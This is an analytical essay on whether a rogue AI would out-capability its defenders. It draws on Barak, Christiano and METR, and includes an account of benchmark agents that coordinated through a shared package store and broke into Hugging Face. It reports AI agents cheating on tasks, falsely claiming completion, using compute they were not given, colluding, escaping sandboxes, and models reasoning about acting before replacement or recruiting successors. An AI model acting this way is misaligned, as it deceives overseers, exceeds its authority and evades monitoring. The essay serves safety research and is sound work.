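# Whether a Rogue AI System Would Be at or Behind the Capability Frontier

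## What it means for a rogue AI to be at or behind the frontier

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, or one that someone misuses to cause serious harm. This definition covers both a model that deceives its developer because its aims have gone wrong and a model that obeys a criminal who asks for help writing malware. The capability frontier is the level of the most capable models at a given time. The subject was largely theoretical until July 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that an unreleased research prototype called IM1 drove most of the activity.

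Some reassuring arguments about rogue AI depend on a guess about where the rogue system would stand relative to the frontier. According to these arguments, by the time any AI can threaten whole societies, many similarly capable systems will exist, and most will work for people who want to stop a rogue. The rogue would then be one system among many and weaker than the forces opposing it.

### The claim that a rogue would be outclassed

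In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability whose goals conflict with ours. His reason is that the damage an unaligned agent can do depends on its power relative to others, not on its absolute power. His example is North Korea, which by the estimate he cites has more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. A state with that arsenal might have ruled the world two hundred years ago, but North Korea today is a pariah that ranks 178th in GDP per capita.

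Barak suggests measuring intelligence, very roughly, in units of compute (processing power). People can use compute for attack, defence or ordinary business. Order holds now because societies spend far more on policing and defence than criminals, terrorist groups and rogue states spend on harm. AI will amplify both kinds of spending, and Barak expects this balance to last as long as the defenders' intelligence dominates the attackers'.

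If only one superintelligence existed and it wanted to destroy humanity, he writes, we would be doomed, so his argument depends on many actors having one. He grants that AI may help attackers more than defenders, which would shift the safe ratio between them, but he doubts that it could shift without limit. The difficulty of an attack may grow faster than its size, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. He also doubts that attackers are usually short of intelligence. In his reading of Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and October 7, more intelligence would often have helped the defender most. His argument also requires the defending systems to pursue the goals that people specified for them, and ensuring that they do is an unsolved technical problem.

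The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that civilisation will by default be devastated once technology reaches a certain level. Barak rejects it because he expects aligned superintelligent systems to discover any dangerous technology before unaligned ones do, which would leave time to prepare. But that only follows if the aligned systems are ahead, since a defender six months behind the rogue AI would tend to make the discovery second.

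Barak's measure is also a quantity, but "outclassed" can refer to either quantity or level of capability. A rogue AI could be as capable as the defenders' best model and still lose because it runs on a thousandth of their hardware. A government could also own most of the world's compute but use it to run models that are a generation old. Barak does not say how far quantity makes up for level, and he says his essay states his views in their strongest form, with the caveats removed.

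An older, more abstract idea comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* by Paul Christiano (2019), an alignment researcher. He assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much. If unaligned AI started with 1% of the world's resources and humans with 99%, humans should then expect to finish with roughly 99% of the influence. Christiano adapts the idea from a game theory proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in a symmetric game where an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had one, the first player could make an arbitrary opening move and then follow the same strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

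Christiano treats this assumption as an approximation that can fail. It requires AI that works for humans as competently as the rogue works for itself, which presupposes that somebody has largely solved the alignment problem. An AI limited to steps its overseers can follow might be unable to reproduce a plan that no human would understand. The defenders also have to know that the rogue exists, since matching its strategy is of little use if they first learn of it from an attack that has already defeated them.

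The proof also relies on one side's loss being the other's gain. Without that assumption, the humans can lose even when both sides have identical weapons, because they have more to lose. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each side has a weapon that gives its user victory with probability 0.6 and ruins everybody with probability 0.4. The humans value victory at 1, survival under the rogue's dominance at 0.7 and ruin at 0. Using the weapon is worth 0.6 to them and conceding is worth 0.7, so they concede. A rogue that considers defeat as bad as ruin has no such reason to hold back.

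A defender with weaker models may be unable to carry out an analogous strategy in the first place. Even with 99% of the resources, a defender cannot copy the rogue's strategy if its models cannot find the software flaws that the rogue finds. Both arguments therefore assume that the defender is using models of comparable capability. This assumption could be false for ordinary reasons. For instance, a government that responded to a serious incident by switching off every powerful model would also be switching off its own best defenses.

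### Two frontiers, and several ways to go rogue

"The frontier" can mean the most capable model that exists anywhere, including unreleased models inside AI companies (the internal frontier), or the most capable model that outside customers can use (the public frontier). Developers work with new models before they sell them, so the internal frontier is ahead by the length of that delay. IM1 shows that this gap matters in practice, because in July 2026 the attacking model was one that no outside defender could have bought.

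The gap between the public and internal frontiers may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, which relays reporting by Axios, describes a debate among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether their latest models should be released publicly or kept for internal use. Keeping a dangerous model in-house denies it to people who would misuse it, but also to hospitals, banks and software maintainers. A claim such as "defenders will have frontier AI" can then be true only of the public frontier.

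What the rogue has done also matters. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) says that phrases like "broke out of containment" lead people to talk past each other, so he distinguishes breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to systems by technical means or trickery, as human criminals do every day. Breaking out means leaving the environment the developer meant to confine the model to. Sourbut notes that both have happened, while full escape and insider infiltration remain hypothetical, though perhaps not for long.

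A model can break into other systems without escaping its own environment. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, only the Hugging Face attack, of the incidents known by August 2026, involved a breakout. In the others, the models already had internet access. These included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to trick real people into inserting malware into an open-source project.

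Full escape requires much more than a breakout. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* gives a useful test for it, based on the idea of a self-sovereign agent from researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley. Such an agent earns revenue, holds the money in a wallet whose keys it controls, buys its own compute and copies itself in order to persist. The July agents met none of these requirements. They took computing power that nobody had given them, but somebody else was paying for every machine they used, and OpenAI could shut down the runs. ITWeb adds that anyone can already buy each of the four ingredients, so only a few purchases separate a misbehaving agent from one that nobody can switch off.

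The closest parallel to insider infiltration is human employment. An organisation has already given an insider access and trust, so the insider does not need to break in. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the study of personnel security to AI, points out that organisations still struggle to understand and manage the risks from trusted human staff after decades of effort, and considers the risks from AI insiders even harder to understand.

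Sourbut's types help sort the main situations in which defenders might face a rogue AI. Each situation also limits how capable the AI can be.

| Situation | Type of activity | Ceiling on the attacker's capability |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model at work inside its own developer | Insider infiltration | The internal frontier |
| The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Breaking out, then breaking in | An unreleased prototype |
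| A frontier model with escaped or stolen weights | Full escape, or theft by people | The internal frontier on the day of the copying |
| A frontier model misused or out of bounds on its provider's servers | Mostly breaking in | The public frontier for a misuser; possibly higher for a model under test |
| An open-weight model turned to attack | Breaking in, with no container to leave | The best open-weight release, plus any later training |

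The weights in the table are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Exfiltration is the copying of weights out of the developer's control, whether by the model itself or by a thief. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and retrain. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, where the provider can monitor it and cut it off.

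### Why anyone would defend with a weaker model

If defenders could always use the best model in existence, no rogue AI could be more capable than they are. In practice, defenders have several reasons, some of them good, to use a less capable model.

The most basic reason to use an older model as a monitor is trust. If the newest model is under suspicion, a second copy of it would share any hidden flaws, and the two might even cooperate. An older model has a longer record, because many people have used it, attacked it and studied its failures. If it was too weak to do much harm unaided, that also provides some assurance. The defender gets a less capable monitor but has a better idea of what it will do.

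In July 2026, access determined which models Hugging Face could use to investigate the attack. Its staff ran into trouble with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safety guardrails on those models misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, and the company used open-weight models to help with the work. A model that refuses a task is no use for that task, however high its benchmark scores. Open-weight models also tend to cost less, which matters when analyzing every line of a large log. Because they run on the user's own hardware, a victim doesn't have to send passwords, customer records or details of an unpatched flaw to an outside company.

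In a July letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued for open weights on the grounds that defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities" when attackers use advanced AI. The companies have a stake in the issue, but the principle seems right. Open-weight models may not meet that standard, though, because they usually trail the best closed models by some months. The Chinese company Moonshot says its own open-weight model, Kimi K3, is behind the top systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

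Another reason to look beyond the best model is that a defender built independently, by another company with a different architecture and training data, might detect what models closely related to the rogue would miss. Barak relies on a similar idea when he says that safety will come from defence in depth, with many imperfect layers, but extra layers only add protection if they fail in different places.

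*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar different models' errors are. It uses answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard; answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard; and ratings from 20 models of how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so for the leaderboards the paper considers only questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong answer. For the résumés, it compares the models' deviations from human ratings.

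Each Helm question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Every pair of models there agreed more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. Some of the overlap is easy to explain. Two versions of Meta's Llama, for example, shared 97% of their wrong answers. But a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

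More accurate models make more similar errors, even after the team controlled for shared developers and, where they had the data, shared architectures. The size of the effect varies by dataset. Their regression for Helm predicts about 60% agreement on errors for two models of average accuracy from different companies. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the coefficients add up to about 74%, while sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points, and sharing both a developer and an architecture adds about 14. A defender choosing among openly available models can therefore reduce shared errors somewhat by switching to a different model family. If Helm is the better guide to the best models across companies, switching suppliers helps little.

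The same coefficients give a modest argument for adding a weaker model to a defence. When a strong Helm model is paired with one that is a standard deviation less accurate than average, the predicted agreement on errors falls from 74% to about 58%, which means the weaker model shares fewer of the strong one's mistakes. Because it also makes more mistakes of its own, this is hardly an argument for relying on it.

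Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers, which is close to what a monitor does. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. It underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked correct answers as wrong when it had got the question wrong. A monitor weaker than the system it watches might similarly flag sound work as suspect, and a defender can be overwhelmed by false alarms as well as miss real problems.

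In a simulated labour market, up to 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices were independent, all 20 would have rejected 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%, of applicants. The actual share was around 20%. This suggests that adding more models to monitor for intrusions may improve safety less than hoped, because the models could all miss the same intrusions. But the 20% overstates how much the models' errors overlap, since some applicants were a poor fit and good recruiters would all have rejected them too.

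The experiments also used exam questions and résumés, and the models tested are now old. Two models that share a misconception about chemistry need not share a disposition to deceive their developers, and no experiment in the paper tests whether they do. The results do undermine the assumption that a model from a different company provides an independent check. In parallel work in 2025, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that takes into account the probabilities models assign to each answer. If that pattern has continued, today's leading models make more similar mistakes than the models in these studies did.

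### Measuring the gap

Comparing rogues and defenders across such different situations takes a common unit, and months are convenient. A model's capability lag is how many months ago the internal frontier stood where that model stands now. Write D for the defender's lag and A for the attacker's. The net gap is

G = D − A

G is positive when the attacker is more capable, negative when the defender is, and zero when they are equally capable. Being at the frontier is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a rogue AI to have an advantage. An attacker eight months behind the frontier is still ahead of a defender who is twelve months behind it (G = 4). If both are at the frontier, the attacker has no advantage.

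A model that nobody improves falls another month behind the frontier for every month of progress it misses. This is true of both a stolen copy and a trusted old monitor, so the gap between them stays the same until someone updates one of them.

Nobody outside the leading companies can say exactly where the internal frontier is. When attacker and defender both use public models, a mistake about the frontier adds the same number of months to D and to A, so it doesn't change the difference between them. But if the attacker is an unreleased model, A is close to zero and D includes a delay that only the developer knows, so a mistake about the frontier does change the difference.

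Converting a lag in months into a capability gap requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score had recently been rising by about 15 points a year, and a September 2026 update put the rate at 14. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long a skilled human would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) estimated that horizons double every 4.2 months, using an 80% success rate. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

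If an attacker is at the internal frontier (A = 0) and the defender's best usable model is six months behind it (D = 6), the net gap (G) is 6 months, or about 7 ECI points at 14 to 15 points a year. If time horizons double every T months, the attacker's time horizon is 2^(G/T) times the defender's. With T = 4, that is 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 times. It would be 4 times if horizons doubled every three months and 2 times if they doubled every six.

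If the defender's model could manage ten-hour tasks, the attacker's could manage tasks of about 28 hours. That figure would be an extrapolation. METR, which developed the measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the best models have already reached that range. The factor of 2.8 compares what the two models can do on test tasks, and doesn't mean that the attacker would win 2.8 times as often. How much the difference matters in an actual contest depends on many other factors.

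A single G also leaves out how uneven AI systems are. Barak describes models that range from middle-school to graduate level depending on the domain. A model that ranks lower overall can still be ahead in a particular skill. Kimi K3 generally trails the leading closed models, but CBS News reports Moonshot's claim that it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot was evaluating its own model, but such a result is not surprising. In principle, each skill has its own lag and therefore its own net gap. An attacker and a defender could have the same ECI score, and so an overall gap of zero, while the attacker is five months ahead at finding software flaws and the defender is correspondingly better at mathematics and translation. Being better at translation would not help the defender much against an attack through an unpatched server.

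## A misaligned model at work inside its own developer

AI companies use a new model for their own engineering before they sell it. If the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend, it could act against the company while everyone outside is still using its predecessors. At the leading company, such a model starts at the internal frontier, so its capability lag is zero. Every defender outside the company has a positive lag, so the net gap favours the model. Defenders inside the company can at best match the model, by guarding it with another copy of itself or another model from the same generation. If they use an older model because they trust it more, they have a positive lag too.

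METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described this problem in January 2025. During internal use, a powerful model could sabotage research, copy its weights out of the company or persuade people to help it, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent any of that. Testing at that point makes sense for products like cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer. Employees could also secretly misuse the model during the same period, though that is a separate problem from misalignment.

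Only one developer at a time can have the most capable internal model. A misaligned model at the third-place company would start at the level of that company's best model, and a rival may have a better one on its own servers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. A rival could therefore help from outside with models that lag very little, but it would first have to learn of the problem, and the affected company would have to give it access. In practice, companies monitor their models with their own models. Rob Wiblin, who presents 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), attributes this to the difficulty of getting permission to use a competitor's.

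A developer that uses a suspect model to monitor itself can test the monitor by mixing fake examples of misconduct with the real records and seeing whether it flags them. If it misses them, the developer knows there is a problem. Flagging them is some evidence that the monitor would flag real misconduct too, though the evidence is weaker if the model can tell the planted examples from real ones. Wiblin reports that companies were not yet running such checks at scale in May 2026, because they mostly did not regard collusion between models as a current concern. Until they do run them, a monitor as capable as the model it watches provides little assurance, since the two may be colluding.

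### From internal use to release

How far outsiders are behind depends on how long a company uses a model internally before releasing it to customers. Companies rarely publish the date internal use began. Dwarkesh Patel gave one of the few available dates in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Cotra that followed the investigators' reports of late August 2026. He said Anthropic had been using Fable, in his view the best model then available to customers, internally since February, and concluded that the public was already six months behind. He gave no source for the February date.

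There is also independent evidence of a delay before release. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in March 2026. Models in that class were not generally released until June, when Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The delay was at least three months, or about four if Patel is right about February.

The four-month delay is only an upper limit on how far customers were behind Anthropic on the day Fable was released. They were four months behind only if a better model had replaced Fable internally soon after February. If Anthropic still had nothing better on its servers in June, customers caught up completely. After the release, the limit rises by a month every month until the next release, which is how Patel gets from four months in June to six at the end of August.

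If an outside defender is four months behind the developer's internal frontier, it is also four months behind a rogue model at that frontier. At recent rates of progress, that gap is about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the rogue's time horizon is twice the defender's.

Two more recent cases have no end date. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Judging by its version number, the model is probably a modest improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began selling in September, so outsiders may be missing little capability. But the case reveals a bias in the averages, because a developer that tests for alignment will release its well-behaved models on schedule and hold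 back the ones that fail. The models most likely to go rogue then have the longest delays. A shelved model is dangerous inside the company only if staff keep running it with tools and permissions, and a developer that withholds a model from customers because it failed such tests also has reason to restrict its own use.

The other case is the model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published on October 6. The Next Web's headline attributed them to "a model it has not released". OpenAI had already credited the same model in September with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, so it had been in use for at least a month, and probably longer given how much it had written. Outsiders can read the proofs but cannot use the model to check their own software. The manuscripts are also little evidence of how good the model is at breaking into computers or at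 concealment, which matter more here than mathematics does.

Cotra worries that the same delay could matter much more if AI greatly accelerates AI research. A company with a few months' lead could then have models far more powerful than anyone else's, and society might have to rely on that company's models, such as Claude, for protection from those same models. With time horizons doubling every four months, a developer that is three months ahead has models with horizons 1.7 times as long as those of the next best. If the doubling time fell to one month, they would be eight times as long. Cotra proposes, among other remedies, requiring companies to sell any model that they use internally. That would bring the delay close to zero and give outside defenders access to the same model that might be misaligned. It would also give criminals access to that model, and it would forbid what OpenAI did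 with GPT-6.1 Astra unless the company stopped using the model altogether.

### METR's inspection of four companies

The best evidence on what such a model could do comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities and how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents at these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

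The agents had strong but very uneven capabilities. METR tested them on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in rebuilding a program or finding a software flaw, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. A METR researcher showed Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for subverting the company's oversight, half of them effective, and the models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones.

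Wiblin gives a more everyday example of the weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in four attempts.

According to METR, the unevenness arises because agents do well when they can make many small attempts, get clear feedback after each and keep what works. A rogue deployment can't practice this way, because any failed attempt may expose it. This offers some protection, but Wiblin points out that companies badly want their models to get better at long-range strategy. If they succeed, ordinary commercial progress will remove that protection.

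Most of the evidence on motive was about cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one of METR's programming tasks once the task was hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it. Another incident was closer to a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account it had been given, but the account had run out of credit. The agent reasoned that the scorer would check only its output, searched online for someone offering a free AI model and used that instead. Agents normally work within a compute limit, so a hard task gives them a reason to look for more compute.

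METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The motives it found were short-term, such as finishing a task or appearing to have finished it. A rogue deployment aimed at passing a coding test is less frightening than one aimed at disempowering humanity, but it too could steal compute and deceive the people looking for it.

METR found that the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. The companies also told METR that their models' architecture made long chains of serial reasoning impossible without written text. A model would therefore have to write out any complicated plan where a monitor could read it. The monitors already in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside found weaknesses,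 but he expected it to catch a misaligned Claude within days, or at most weeks.

METR concluded that agents at the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, and it would not have survived a high-priority effort to shut it down.

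METR acknowledges the limits of its access. Any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its information, so the four that remained were those willing to be described. They could redact or anonymise non-public facts, and METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it could not solidly defend the claim and the claim mattered little to the main question. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The public version therefore does not show whether the company with the most capable model had the best or the worst controls, and readers would need to know this to apply the findings to the internal frontier.

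The findings are also becoming outdated. METR's assessment ended on March 16, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they roughly tripled between mid-March and early October. That trend mainly covers the kinds of tasks agents were already good at, and nobody has published a comparable trend for stealth.

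### Hiding on borrowed compute

A developer has advantages over a rogue model inside the company even without a better model of its own. The developer owns the hardware, keeps the records and can cut the power. An outside victim of the same model would have none of these advantages.

The rogue model has to stay unnoticed, which Wiblin describes as a long chain of tasks with no room for a serious mistake. It needs to know what is monitoring it and keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. The machines it uses also leave traces in access logs, network records and bills. If somebody becomes suspicious, these records must all be consistent, and investigators need to find only one contradiction. A defender with a weaker model can find one, because comparing a bill with a list of approved jobs doesn't require much intelligence.

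The rogue would also have little compute. According to Wiblin's summary of METR's work, an agent could obtain roughly as much compute as the employee it works for, and an unmonitored foothold might be enough to run about one copy of a frontier model. The developer runs vastly more than that. Boaz Barak thinks power depends on one's share of the world's compute. If he is right, this rogue would have negligible power, even though its model is as good as any that exists.

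The amount of compute available can also affect how capable a model is. The philosopher Toby Ord explained in an 80,000 Hours interview that developers can improve results either by training a larger model or by letting a model reason for longer on each task, which is called inference scaling. If longer reasoning replaces a tenfold increase in training compute, every use of the model takes about ten times as much compute. To match two generations of improvement, each worth a hundredfold increase in training compute, a user would have to use 10,000 times as much compute per task. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, inferred that when the first dangerous model appears, there may not be enough compute in the world to run the number of copies a rebellion would need.

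The same argument applies to a rogue on borrowed machines. If it needs long, expensive reasoning to solve hard problems, it loses some of that ability when its compute is limited. It could have the weights of the best model and still perform like one from several months earlier, while the developer runs its monitors at full strength. In net-gap terms, the attacker's lag would then be above zero. However, Ord did not expect the costs to stay high forever, so the same reasoning would become cheaper for a rogue that waits.

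A developer can use these advantages only if it knows about the rogue, and finding one increasingly depends on AI. Cotra, who helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, said the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts. They had no protection against that model lying to them or deliberately doing a poor job. She doubts they would have noticed, because models make so many careless mistakes that a deliberate omission would look like carelessness.

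On July 19, agents in another OpenAI evaluation gained administrator access to one of the company's own computing clusters. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, this set off the company's alarm and led it to discover the Hugging Face attack, which had begun more than a week earlier. Cotra described the agents as very loud once they had access, and OpenAI shut them down quickly. The episode fits METR's finding that agents could gain access but not keep it. It is weaker evidence about agents that are trying to avoid detection. Cotra pointed out that the July agents had barely thought about human oversight and had focused on deceiving an automated scorer because they had read that one would check their work. She thinks the same models might have tried just as hard to deceive humans if they had read that humans would check it.

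### Acting before replacement

A misaligned model might go rogue before it is overwhelmingly strong, even if waiting would give it a better chance of success. Ord has suggested that this could happen because developers replace their models every few months. A model that knows this may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us", as otto.barten and Martin (2025) put it in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They think early, badly judged takeover attempts are plausible if misaligned models arise, and they give two simpler reasons besides self-preservation. A model may have a misaligned goal that falls well short of taking over the world and so needs no great superiority, or it may overestimate its chances.

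Whether the threat of replacement has this effect depends on what the model thinks will happen if it does nothing. Let p be its chance of success if it acts now. Count success as 1 and a failed attempt as 0, on the assumption that the developer would respond by training later models to be as different as possible. Let v be the value to the model of accepting replacement, which depends on how far its successors will pursue the same aims and how likely they are to succeed. The model should act now if

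p > v

In an invented example, p is 0.05. A model that expects its successors to have quite different aims might put v at 0.02, and it would act despite a 95% chance of failure. If it expected them to share its aims and be far more capable, it might put v at 0.2 and wait. Ord's argument is therefore strongest when each generation has different misaligned aims. If training keeps producing the same misaligned aims, a model can wait for its successors to act, and the developer gets no warning. A model also has less to lose from being replaced if the developer keeps its weights and might run it again.

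The argument assumes a model that cares about its own future or its long-term aims, but METR found no such agents outside artificial scenarios. In the recorded cases, the deadline that mattered was the end of a task. Cotra said that the July agents thought constantly about how much of their compute budget remained, and that they mostly recruited agents with little budget left to run risky experiments. This is a kind of early action, but the deadline was hours away instead of months.

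If Ord is right, a frontier model that acts in 2026 has the same net lead in months over outside defenders as one that waits until 2029, provided the delay before release stays the same. But the earlier model is weaker in absolute terms, and many of the defences inside a company are not AI models. Engineers who can read a log or disconnect a server do not improve on a four-month cycle, so they have a better chance of stopping an earlier attempt.

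### Recruiting successors

In Cotra's scenario, the rogue starts small and recruits its successors, so it does not have to choose between acting now and leaving matters to them. A hundred, a thousand or perhaps ten thousand agents take a fraction of the company's compute without anyone noticing. When the developer finishes training a new model, which she says now happens every few weeks, the rogue agents contact it and tell it how to join them. If they have deeper access to the company's systems, they might tamper with the model's training data to make it loyal. The more capable recruits help hide and expand the deployment. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its research to AI, including some to the rogue agents.

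Recruiting new models would remove a weakness of any rogue made from a single model. Such a rogue falls behind as the developer trains better models and uses them as monitors. Suppose the company trusts a new model as a monitor after three months of testing, so the defender's lag stays at 3 months. A rogue that still runs January's frontier model in September has a lag of about 8, and the net gap is 3 − 8 = −5, which favours the company. If the rogue can recruit each new model within a month, its lag stays at about 1, the net gap stays at 3 − 1 = 2 in the rogue's favour, and the company gains nothing by waiting.

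The deployment first has to survive until there is somebody to recruit. If the chance of detection is 20% a week, it has a 17% chance of lasting eight weeks and a 0.3% chance of lasting six months. If the chance is 2% a week, those figures are 85% and 59%. These weekly rates are invented, and the calculation treats each week as independent. The estimate of days or weeks from METR's researcher at Anthropic suggests a rate closer to 20%. Cotra expects a successful deployment to lower the rate over time by compromising the company's security tools. Growth could also raise it, because more agents produce more bills, traffic and chances of a mistake. METR judged in the spring that a deployment could be small or conspicuous, but Cotra's scenario needs one that grows without becoming conspicuous.

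The new models must also agree to join. Each recruitment attempt is risky for the rogue, since a well-aligned successor would report it. Cotra's evidence from July is discouraging, because few of the agents she studied considered notifying humans, and those few decided against it. But those agents had a reason to cooperate, since most of them had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat on the same evaluation. A new model working on something else would not share that kind of interest with the rogue.

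Some kinds of inheritance do not require recruitment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the July investigation, argues that unsanctioned coordination among current agents could make a later takeover possible even if the models remain mostly short-sighted. Ideas and habits might spread from agent to agent and into future models, or the agents might leave security systems deeply compromised. There is already a small example. According to OpenAI's account, as Cotra relayed it, the agents of July 19 ran on a different model from the earlier group, which was no longer running. Nobody had recruited the new agents, but they found the message board that the earlier group had used, built on the research there and completed a way of tampering with their tasks that the earlier group had not managed to complete.

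That lasted only days and took place within one company's evaluations, which is far from a deployment that lasts through several model generations. Cotra was unsure whether agents could already maintain a covert, persistent deployment, but thought it quite likely that they could within six months unless security improved dramatically. She accepts that slower progress would give people more chances to notice, but doesn't think twice as much time would guarantee that they did. The most useful precaution may be for a developer to search its systems and clear out leftover files, credentials and unexplained jobs before it switches on a new model, so that the new model starts without whatever the last one left behind.

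## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face: frontier agents against an open-weight defender

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented real case of frontier agents against a defender using a non-frontier model. The agents started inside OpenAI's systems but did their most serious damage outside them. Hugging Face couldn't read the agents' reasoning or shut down their machines, and it didn't know whose model it was facing. It investigated the attack with an open-weight model less capable than the attackers.

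### From a benchmark to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent gets a target program and a specified flaw, and must use the flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. It ran the test in sandboxes, virtual computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another, but the agents could still install software through Artifactory, a package store that the sandboxes shared.

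Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that the specified flaw offers no way into 30% to 40% of the target programs, according to two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

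OpenAI had several warnings. In May, agents in training runs left notes for each other in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet, and one internal team saw some of this. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

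The new tests used tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed it could leave messages for the others as folder names in Artifactory, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. By the end of July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

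The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without an attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI had not implemented it, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

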